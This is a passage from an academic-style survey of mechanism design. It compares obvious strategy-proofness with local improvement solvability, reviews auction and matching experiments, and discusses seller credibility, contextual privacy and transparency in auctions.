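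A game that meets Catonini and Xue's standard is strategy-proof. In one-shot games, their standard coincides with Li's obvious strategy-proofness. In staged games, neither standard implies the other, and games that meet Catonini and Xue's standard can implement some social choice functions that no obviously strategy-proof game can.

### Comparing neighbouring bids

In Zhang's main proposal, the agent searches for her dominant strategy step by step. She starts with any strategy and compares it only with its *neighbours*, such as the bids one dollar higher and lower. She moves to a neighbour whenever one improves on her current strategy, meaning that it is at least as good in every case and strictly better in some.

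In the sealed-bid auction for the book, two neighbouring bids give different results only if the highest rival bid equals the lower of the two. The higher bid then wins at that price, and the lower one ties and gets nothing.

| Bids compared | Highest rival bid that matters | Gain from making the higher bid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | $3.50 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | $2.50 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | $1.50 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 | $0.50 |
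| 4 and 5 | 4 | −$0.50 |
| 5 and 6 | 5 | −$1.50 |
| 6 and 7 | 6 | −$2.50 |

A bidder who starts below 4 therefore moves up, and one who starts above it moves down. Going from 7 to 4 takes three steps, and she has to consider only one rival bid at each, whereas comparing 7 with 4 directly means considering all three rival bids at once.

Zhang calls a mechanism *local improvement solvable* if all strategies without an improving neighbour give the agent the same payoffs in every case. Those strategies are then exactly the agent's dominant strategies. The standard implies strategy-proofness, and the two are equivalent if every strategy is a neighbour of every other. The standard becomes stricter as strategies have fewer neighbours.

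When agents submit rankings, Zhang treats two lists as neighbours if they differ by a swap of adjacent items. Suppose a rule is strategy-proof, involves no chance and allows any strict ranking. If swapping a and b changes what an agent receives from x to y, then x must rank above y in the first list and below it in the second. Otherwise, an agent whose true ranking is one of the lists would gain by submitting the other. The lists disagree only about the order of a and b, so x and y must be those two items.

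It follows that serial dictatorship, top trading cycles and deferred acceptance are all local improvement solvable, provided that the order of every adjacent pair on every list might matter. This condition can fail, for example when an agent who ranks four items a, b, c, d knows she chooses second and submits a, c, d, b. Swapping the last two items changes nothing, because she always gets one of her first two entries, and either of the other adjacent swaps makes her worse off. She therefore keeps a list that gives her c instead of b whenever a has been taken.

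The result also depends on which strategies count as neighbours. In the ascending auction, a strategy might be to leave at 2 but, if still in after that, to stay until 6. Changing only the decision at 2 would expose the bidder to a loss, and changing only a later decision would have no effect. The auction therefore fails if neighbours differ in a single action but passes if they differ by one step in the planned exit price. Zhang chooses neighbours based on how the choices are presented. This is reasonable, but it gives the analyst some freedom to decide which mechanisms pass.

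### Three games on which the standards disagree

In the pick-a-number game, two players each choose a whole number from 0 to K. Each receives their own number plus λ times the other's, where λ is greater than K. Suppose K is 5 and λ is 10. A player always gains one by raising her number by one, so she should choose 5. But 5 is not obviously dominant, because choosing 5 gives her only 5 if the other player chooses 0, while choosing 4 gives her 4 + 50 = 54 if the other player chooses 5.

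With λ = 1, a staged version would be obviously strategy-proof. The players take turns raising their numbers by one, and neither can resume after stopping. If both have reached 2, stopping gives a player at most 2 + 5 = 7, and continuing to 5 gives her at least 5 + 2 = 7. With λ = 10, stopping could give her 52, while continuing to 5 might give her only 25. A player has the same reason to choose the highest number in both games, but Zhang proves that no staged version is obviously strategy-proof when λ is greater than K.

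Chess raises the opposite problem. Suppose White makes a losing move now and also plans a losing move in a position that the correct move might have led to. Correcting only the first mistake may lead White into the second, and correcting only the second has no effect because play never reaches that position. White's strategy may therefore have no neighbour that improves on it, even though it is not a winning strategy.

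Sudoku involves no other players. If only the correct grid earns a point, the puzzle is strongly obviously strategy-proof, since no wrong entry can do better than a right one. But comparing a grid that has two wrong cells with the grids that differ from it in one cell doesn't help the player, because they all score zero.

| Game | Obviously strategy-proof | Strongly obviously strategy-proof | Local improvement solvable |
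|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a number, with λ greater than K | No | No | Yes |
| Chess, for White, if White can force a win | Yes | No | No |
| Sudoku | Yes | Yes | No |

Nagel and Saitto's measure of complexity has similar anomalies. Roughly, it counts the actions that remain after removing any action whose best result is no better than another action's worst. Pick-a-number with K = 5 scores six, the highest possible score for six choices, and Sudoku scores one.

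These examples show that people can find a game hard for reasons unrelated to other players' behaviour. They are less convincing as support for Zhang's alternative standard. An easy Sudoku and a hard one both fail that standard in the same way, because it depends only on whether a completed grid is correct, whereas people solve the puzzle by checking rows, columns and boxes.

### A clock that bidders only watch

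John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin found in 1987 that people overbid in sealed-bid second-price auctions. Li's 2017 experiment confirmed that bidders play their dominant strategy more often in an ascending auction than in a sealed-bid one. Li attributed the difference to obvious strategy-proofness. But his ascending auction also displayed a rising price and showed bidders when their rivals left, so the comparison could not separate the effects of these features from the effect of obvious strategy-proofness.

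Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch separated them in an experiment, published in 2022, that is central to Zhang's argument. They assigned 340 participants in Berlin to different auction formats, in which groups of four bid for a money prize worth up to €130 to each bidder. Some participants submitted sealed bids and then watched a price clock rise, with each bidder dropping out automatically at the price they had bid. They could not act once the clock started, so this was still a sealed-bid auction and was not obviously strategy-proof. Others bid live as the clock rose, and only some of them could see when their rivals dropped out.

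The table shows the share of the gap between the sealed-bid auction and the full ascending auction that each change closed. The researchers measured how far losing bids were from the bidders' true values, and calculated these shares after the first three auctions.

| Change | Is honesty obviously dominant afterwards? | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bidders watch a clock after submitting sealed bids | No | About half |
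| They bid live on the clock | Yes | 12%, not statistically significant |
| They also see rivals leave | Yes | Almost 40% |

Bidders in all formats tended to bid too little at first. With ordinary sealed bids, many later bid too much, and eventually about 40 per cent of bids exceeded the bidder's value by more than €1. In every format with a clock, that share stayed below 20 per cent.

Live bidding helped at the very beginning. In the first auction, average deviations were €6–10 with a live clock and €12–15 with sealed bids. By their second auction, those who only watched the clock were bidding at least as accurately as live bidders had in their first. They remained about one auction behind the live bidders in learning to bid honestly, or two when the clock also showed rivals leaving. After ten auctions, the experimenters added a random mark-up to the price to make the rules less familiar,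 and live bidding gave no initial advantage under the new rules. This is weak evidence about beginners because the participants already had ten auctions of practice.

Zhang proposes that a rising clock leads bidders to compare each price with the next. The researchers' statistical models of bidding support this. In every format with a clock, including those with sealed bids, a model in which people decide at each price whether to continue fits best. Without a clock, a model in which they evaluate all possible bids at once fits better. But participants with sealed bids saw the clock only after bidding, so they may instead have learned from watching the consequences of their bids. Zhang acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

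### Rankings, menus and tentative picks

Li's experiment with serial dictatorship had four players and four goods. Li reports that 93 per cent of games ended in the dominant-strategy outcome when the players took turns choosing from what was left, compared with 64 per cent when they submitted rankings. The most common mistake was to swap the two favourite goods.

Inácio Bó and Rustamdjan Hakimov tested an intermediate procedure in work published in 2024. Participants pick one object from a menu, but the pick is tentative. Anyone whose pick is rejected sees a smaller menu and picks again. This breaks the decision into simple choices, but it is not obviously strategy-proof. The table gives the rates of truthful play that Zhang reports:

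| Rule | Submit a ranking | Make tentative picks | Obviously strategy-proof game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship | 72% | 75% | 98% |
| Top trading cycles, acyclic priorities | 56% | 67% | 77% |
| Top trading cycles, cyclic priorities | 35% | 55% | None exists |

Tentative picks significantly increased truthful play under top trading cycles but not under serial dictatorship. The top trading cycles results are harder to interpret, because an agent's picks can affect other agents' menus and truthful play may be only an equilibrium strategy.

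The jump from 75 to 98 per cent under serial dictatorship is weaker support for Li than it appears, because participants did not receive better objects in the obviously strategy-proof game than with tentative picks. Many of the mistakes that game prevented were therefore probably harmless. For example, someone with low priority might skip a popular object that others were bound to take. This objection does not apply to Li's 93 and 64 per cent, which measure outcomes, but his comparison changed both the information sets and the way participants made their choices.

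Asking for one choice at a time can also help where no obviously strategy-proof game exists. Bó and Hakimov (2020) had students apply to one college at a time under deferred acceptance and learn the result before applying again. This produced stable matchings significantly more often than submitting rankings did. In this version, applying honestly is an equilibrium strategy but not a dominant one, and students again received feedback along the way.

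Breaking a decision into steps can backfire if people have to get every step right. Alexander Brown, Daniel Stephenson and Rodrigo Velez, in *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms* (2024), tested an obviously strategy-proof version of the uniform rule, in which allocations move one unit at a time. Zhang reports that participants' actions matched the dominant strategy more often than in the direct mechanism, but the group reached the right allocation no more often. The experimenters attributed the lack of improvement to mistakes that accumulated over several moves. Someone who gets each move right 95 per cent of the time will get five in a row right only about 77 per cent of the time. This favours Pycia and Troyan's strictest standard, under which each agent needs to move only once.

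### Do information sets or presentation make the difference?

The passive clock is the best evidence that presentation matters, because it closed about half of the gap without changing anyone's information sets. Letting bidders see rivals leave does change their information sets, and this closed most of the rest. Li's theory does not predict this second effect, since honest bidding is already obviously dominant on a clock that hides rivals' exits. Information sets therefore seem to matter in auctions partly because of what bidders learn from them, and not only because they make a worst-case comparison possible.

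Explaining the rules differently does not always increase honest reporting. Yannai Gonczarowski, Ori Heffetz and Clayton Thomas (2023) told some bidders in a sealed-bid second-price auction that their rivals' bids fix a price and that their own bid determines only whether they buy at that price. This description makes it easier to see why honest bidding is safe, but it had no detectable effect on bidding. A similar description did increase honest reporting in a median-voting mechanism.

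Other experiments suggest that a live clock changes how people think about bidding. Sotiris Georganas, Dan Levin and Peter McGee found that changing the payoffs from bids other than the dominant one greatly affected sealed bids. McGee and Levin later found that similar changes had little effect in ascending auctions. People who submit sealed bids may weigh the likely gains and losses of overbidding, while people in an ascending auction only decide whether the current price is acceptable.

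Zhang proposes comparing two auctions of several identical units to test whether the way choices are presented affects bidding, without changing whether honesty is obviously dominant. In the first, bidders would decide about one unit at a time as the price rises. In the second, they would state how many units they want at each price. Neither auction is obviously strategy-proof for a bidder who wants two or more units, and both would reveal the same information, so better bidding in the first would have to come from the way bidders make their choices.

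For now, the best choice probably depends on how often people will play. Regular bidders in sealed-bid auctions can learn from a clock that they only watch, which is easy to add and leaves the rules unchanged. School applicants usually submit a single ranking and cannot learn from earlier rounds, so an easy first decision matters more for them. If no suitable staged game exists, the designer could offer practice. In the experiment on the uniform rule, a mechanism that gave participants feedback before they played for real did better than the obviously strategy-proof one.

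## Check what the designer could do unseen and what agents must reveal

Honest bidding is safe in a second-price auction only if the seller really charges the second-highest bid. Every game so far has depended on a designer who follows the rules. The designer also learns a lot about the agents while running the game, and may use that information later.

### Charging for a bid that nobody made

Ann bids 10 in a sealed second-price auction and Ben bids 6. Ann should pay 6, but the seller tells her that the second-highest bid was 9 and charges her 9.

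| Bidder | What the bidder sees | What would explain it under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, who bid 10 | She wins and pays 9 | Ben bid 9 |
| Ben, who bid 6 | He loses and pays nothing | Ann bid more than 6 |

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, model this kind of cheating with a seller who telephones the bidders one at a time. In each call, the seller tells the bidder which information set he or she has reached and which replies the rules allow. Bidders know only what was said in their own calls, whether they won and what they paid. A deviation by the seller is *safe* if what each bidder observes could also have happened under the rules, given some values for the other bidders. The values that explain one bidder's observations may contradict those that explain another's, as they do for Ann and Ben. An auction is *credible* if no safe deviation would raise the seller's expected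 revenue.

The seller may also deviate before the end. Akbarpour and Li give the example of a middleman who should pass a seller's price on to a buyer and take 10 per cent, but who can quote the buyer a higher price and keep the difference.

Such cheating happens. Akbarpour and Li quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting customer his full mail bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was considerably lower. A bidder who expects this should bid less than her value, so bidding her value is a dominant strategy only if the seller follows the rules.

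### Static, strategy-proof or credible

Akbarpour and Li prove that an optimal auction cannot be static, strategy-proof and credible at once. A static auction is a one-shot game, and an optimal one maximises the seller's expected revenue, given that bidders play an equilibrium and may stay out. The basic result assumes that:

- the seller has one item, which is worth nothing to the seller;
- bidders have independent private values from the same distribution;
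- the distribution is *regular*, which means that v − (1 − F(v))/f(v) rises with v, where F(v) is the probability that a bidder's value is at most v and f is the density;
- only the winner pays;
- the seller communicates with each bidder privately.

With the right reserve price, all four standard auctions are optimal under these assumptions:

| Auction | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
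| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |
| Descending (Dutch) | No | No | Yes |

The conflict arises because the winner's price must depend on the other bids, and not on her own, for honest bidding to be a dominant strategy. In a static auction, the seller sees all the bids before announcing that price and can pretend that the others bid more than they did.

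In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid and knows what it was, so the seller cannot charge her more without her noticing. Choosing another winner would not raise more money, because the rules already select the highest bid. But a bidder who bids her full value gains nothing by winning, so the auction is not strategy-proof.

An ascending auction keeps the dominant strategy and prevents the seller from learning how much more the winner would pay. Suppose values are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10, which makes the optimal reserve 5. Ben quits at 6. The seller could pretend that Ben is still bidding and ask Ann for 7, but the seller knows only that her value lies between 6 and 10. She would accept with probability 3/4, so the expected revenue would be 5.25, less than the 6 the seller could have had for certain.

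With a reserve of only 2, the seller could gain by pretending. If Ben quit at 3, pretending until the price reached 5 would bring in 5 with probability 5/7, or about 3.57 on average, which is more than 3. Akbarpour and Li's general argument explains why the reserve matters. Ann's best strategy is to stay until the price reaches her value, whatever the seller does undetected. If a safe deviation were profitable, the seller could therefore announce it as the rule and bidders would behave the same way, so the original auction would not have been optimal.

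A designer who might cheat should not get all the reports at once, which weakens the case for direct mechanisms. Akbarpour and Li show that in any credible auction, a bidder who might win without being asked to act again must already know what she would pay. So if her price depends on Ben's value, she must learn about that value during the auction.

Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, find that when the seller has private information, even the optimal first-price auction is not credible, while the ascending auction still is. Suppose Ann has bid 6 and the seller has not yet heard from Ben. The seller can tell Ben that the reserve is 6, which Ben might attribute to the seller's high costs. If Ben values the item at more than 6, he will now bid at least 6, perhaps more than he had intended. Otherwise, Ann still buys it for 6. One remedy is to keep the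 reserve secret, so that the seller has no announcement to adjust.

Cryptography offers a way around the trilemma. In *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (2020), Ferreira and Weinberg have bidders commit cryptographically to their bids before revealing them, so that the bids are hidden at first and cannot be changed later. Their two-round auction is optimal, strategy-proof and credible if the seller lacks the computing power to break the commitments. According to *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023), it also requires the distribution of bidders' values to have a tail no heavier than an exponential one, so that very high values are rare. Later designs relax this condition.

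### Ask only what the outcome requires

A seller can follow every rule of an auction and still misuse the information bidders reveal. Texas and other states alleged in a lawsuit that Google had used advertisers' losing bids to set individual minimum prices for them in later auctions.

Haupt and Hitzig (2021), in *Contextually Private Mechanisms*, propose that the designer should learn only what the outcome requires. Suppose the other agents' types are θ₋ᵢ, and the designer can tell that agent i has type θᵢ and not θᵢ′. If f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) = f(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ), the designer has violated agent i's *contextual privacy*. A way of asking questions is contextually private if it never leads to such a violation.

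The order of the questions can determine who loses privacy. In the swap between two owners, Ann and Ben, for example, the designer asks the second owner only if the first says yes.

| Ann wants to swap | Ben wants to swap | Needless disclosure if Ann answers first | Needless disclosure if Ben answers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | None | None |
| Yes | No | Ann's yes | None |
| No | Yes | None | Ben's yes |
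| No | No | Ann's no | Ben's no |

In the last row, neither could cause a swap by changing their answer alone, but they could by both changing their answers. Haupt and Hitzig prove that whenever a group is in this position, questioning agents one at a time violates the privacy of at least one member. This happens because someone has to answer before the designer knows whether the answer will matter.

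The second-price auction has the same problem. If the bidders' values are 10, 6 and 6, the two lower bidders can reduce the price together but not alone. A first-price auction avoids the problem if the seller lowers the price until somebody accepts, because the seller learns nothing more about the losers than the outcome requires.

The designer can do better if it is possible to count agents without identifying them. In a second-price auction with whole-number values of 10, 6 and 4, the designer could ask whether at least two bidders have values above 5, and then whether at least two have values above 6. The answers, yes and no, fix the price at 6. The designer then only has to find out who would pay more than 6, and never learns whether the lowest value is 4 or 3. The table gives the results that Haupt and Hitzig (2022), in *Contextual Privacy*, report for both kinds of question:

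| Rule | Private with questions to one agent at a time? | Private if the designer can also count anonymously? |
|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship | Yes | Yes |
| First-price auction | Yes | Yes |
| Second-price auction | No | Yes |
| Market-clearing price for buyers and sellers | No | Yes, under further conditions |
| Deferred acceptance | No | No |
| Top trading cycles | No | No |

Choosing the median ideal point also violates the standard when the designer questions voters one at a time. The standard therefore excludes several of the most widely used strategy-proof rules, and a designer who uses one can only try to limit the violations.

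Haupt and Hitzig do this for the second-price auction with a procedure that keeps only two bidders active at a time. Suppose Ann, Ben, Cat and Dan have values of 4, 3, 8 and 2. In an ordinary ascending auction, Dan says that his value is above 1 but not above 2, which reveals it exactly. In the new procedure, the designer starts with Ann and Ben. Ben drops out at 3, so Cat joins. After Ann drops out at 4, the designer asks Dan for the first time whether his value is above 4. He says no, and Cat wins at a price of 4. The designer has learned Ben's exact value needlessly, but knows only that Dan's is at most 4.

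No procedure that questions bidders one at a time could remove all the violations without adding others. An alternative starts from the highest possible value and works down, which protects losers better but exposes some winners. Haupt and Hitzig suggest that losers need protection most when the same bidders return repeatedly, as advertisers do. Honesty is a dominant strategy in both procedures, but Haupt and Hitzig show that it is obviously dominant in the ascending one.

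### Protecting losers helps the seller cheat

A descending procedure also lets the seller overcharge the winner. Suppose three bidders have values of 100, 10 and 1, and the seller works down from 100 to find the two highest. The seller never learns how far the lowest value is below 10, but learns the highest value, 100, before finding the second-highest, 10, which should set the price. The seller can then charge 100 and let the winner believe that a rival's value was also 100.

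Nakamura and Okamoto (2026) prove in *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* that this conflict is unavoidable with at least three bidders and three possible values, if the seller questions bidders privately and does not randomise. They require only that the seller learn nothing that distinguishes between two possible values of a loser when both are strictly below the price, which is less privacy than Haupt and Hitzig require. Even so, every second-price procedure that meets this requirement has a safe deviation that sometimes raises revenue and never lowers it.

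The first informative question gives the seller an opportunity to overcharge. Suppose it goes to Ann. Two of her rivals might both have the highest possible value, and then she would lose at the same price whichever lower value she had. The seller is therefore not allowed to distinguish between those lower values, so the question can reveal only whether Ann has the highest one. If she does, the seller can work out all her later honest answers without asking, and questions the others first. If Ann wins, the seller asks her the questions she would have been asked at the highest possible price, and charges her that price. The losers see what they would have seen anyway.

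Nakamura and Okamoto show that the overcharge can reach almost the full range of values when the possible values are close together. An ascending procedure can remove the seller's incentive to cheat if the seller has to sell, but it exposes low losing values, as it did Dan's. A designer who runs second-price auctions by private message must therefore choose between protecting the losers' information and protecting the winner from being overcharged.

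### Let agents check the result

Public information can limit cheating because agents can compare it with what they know. If the seller in the first example had to publish the price, Ben would see that it was 9 and know that he had bid only 6. With a third bidder, Dan, who bid 4, publishing the price is no longer enough, because Ben and Dan could each believe that the other had bid 9.

The bidders would discover the lie if they compared bids. Akbarpour and Li extend their definition to groups whose members share what they have seen, so that one explanation has to fit everything the group has seen. Merging groups can only reduce the number of safe deviations. Telling each bidder privately what has happened so far does not have this effect, because the seller can falsify that message too, as Nakamura and Okamoto point out.

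How much agents need to see depends on the rule. Suppose a clerk collects sealed rankings for a serial dictatorship in which Ann chooses first, Ben second and Cat last. Ann's favourite is b, Ben ranks the items a, c, b, and Cat likes a best. Ben should get a, but the clerk gives a to Cat and c to Ben. Ben cannot object, because he would also have received c if Ann had taken a. A public list of who got what would expose the clerk, since Ben would see that Ann has b. The list reveals Ann's favourite but not the rest of her ranking. In a second-price auction, by contrast, a list of who won does not show whether the price is right.

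Haupt and Hitzig mention that Grigoryan and Möller compare mechanisms by how much information is needed to determine whether the outcome is correct. Wang and Zheng cite Möller's later work on transparency, among other research, in favour of staged games.

The timing of disclosure also affects incentives. If the seller publishes all the bids after the last one has arrived, nobody can react to them during the auction, so honesty remains a dominant strategy. If the seller publishes them earlier, honesty may no longer be dominant, as happened with early disclosure in serial dictatorship. Even late publication can distort bids if the same people meet again. Ann can use the published bids to check that she paid the right amount, but she also learns what Ben and Dan were willing to pay. Either of them might bid below his value to hide it from her and the seller.
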